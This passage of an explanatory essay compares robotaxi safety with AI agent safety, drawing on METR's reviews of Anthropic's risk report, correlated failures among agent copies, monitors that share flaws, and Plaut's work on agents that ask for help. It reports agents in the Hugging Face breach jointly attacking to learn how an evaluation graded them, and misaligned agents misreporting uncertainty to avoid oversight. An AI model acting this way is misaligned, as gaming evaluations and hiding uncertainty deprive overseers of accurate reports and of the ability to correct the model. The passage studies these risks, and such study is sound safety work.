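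The safety case for Anthropic's models illustrates the difference. In October 2026, METR staff reviewed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

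The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions. Since the conclusion was uncomfortable for the company, its veto power probably did little to soften the conclusion.

A safety case that depends on limited ability weakens with every more capable release. A time horizon that doubles every four months, in line with METR's estimates for software and reasoning tasks, grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's did, grows about 1.5-fold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour among its limitations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, notes that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

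METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the automation of AI research, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Waymo's cars do not help design the next version of their software, so the driving record does not show how well safety checks keep up when a system speeds up its own development.

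### Copies that fail together or influence one another

Waymo's cars share software, which is why seven of them entered the same closed lanes on one day. Identical AI agents have the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each doing one task per round and failing on 0.1% of tasks. If the failures are independent, one copy fails per round on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same round is about one in nine million. If the copies share a flaw and all meet its trigger in the same round, they all fail together in one round out of 1,000. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a company that has planned for one or two failures at a time could lose control when all 1,000 copies fail at once.

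A monitor helps less if it has the same flaw as the system it monitors, a point Plaut makes about using one AI system to supervise another. But a single update can remove a shared flaw from every copy of the system.

Language-model agents may also pass bad behaviour to each other. They read each other's messages and results while they work, so their behaviour can change between software releases. Robotaxis react to one another's movements, but one car does not learn to enter closed lanes by watching another do so. Their behaviour changes through software releases that the company has reviewed.

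The Hugging Face breach may be an example. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found the shared message board joined the attack, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as an attempt to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The breach was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how many would have attacked without reading the others' messages.

A developer who tests each agent alone could miss such behaviour, because the other agents are part of the conditions an agent meets in use. The closest equivalent in driving is testing one car on an empty road, which would also miss problems that appear in traffic. But Waymo can test in traffic before it removes the driver, whereas the conditions an agent meets depend on what all the other agents have recently done.

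### Harm that no update can undo

Improving a system from field data requires failures to learn from. In Koopman's example, a company records 1,000 surprises in a billion miles and then fixes what it has seen. This is tolerable because most surprises on the road end in a hard stop or a dented bumper. Some kill people, but each crash affects a limited number of people and the company can still correct the software. If each surprise instead had a one in 1,000 chance of causing damage too large to repair, a developer that learned from 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of causing such damage at least once.

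Plaut uses a simple example to show that better learning methods alone cannot remove the problem. An agent has two buttons, one that gives it a reward of 1 forever and one that gives it a reward of 0 forever. It can learn which is which only by pressing one, and that choice is permanent. Any guarantee of safety therefore needs something besides trial and error, such as a mentor who already knows which button is better.

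Theoretical results are encouraging when an agent can ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor, even when some errors are permanent, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity exactly. Nobody has such a measure for requests to a general agent, and the CoinRun detectors failed on a much simpler problem.

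A cruder form of caution already helps. Plaut's group told agents running on 12 language models that they had to quit a task if they could not rule out negative consequences. Across 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The gain may have come from simply mentioning safety rather than from the option to quit, because the experiment did not separate the two.

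All these methods resemble a robotaxi that stops and calls for assistance, and they depend on the system asking when it should. Waymo can rely on this because its cars have no goal that calling remote staff would interfere with. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He therefore proposes using the approach during training to keep an agent uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask, rather than using it to catch an agent that has already learned the wrong objective.
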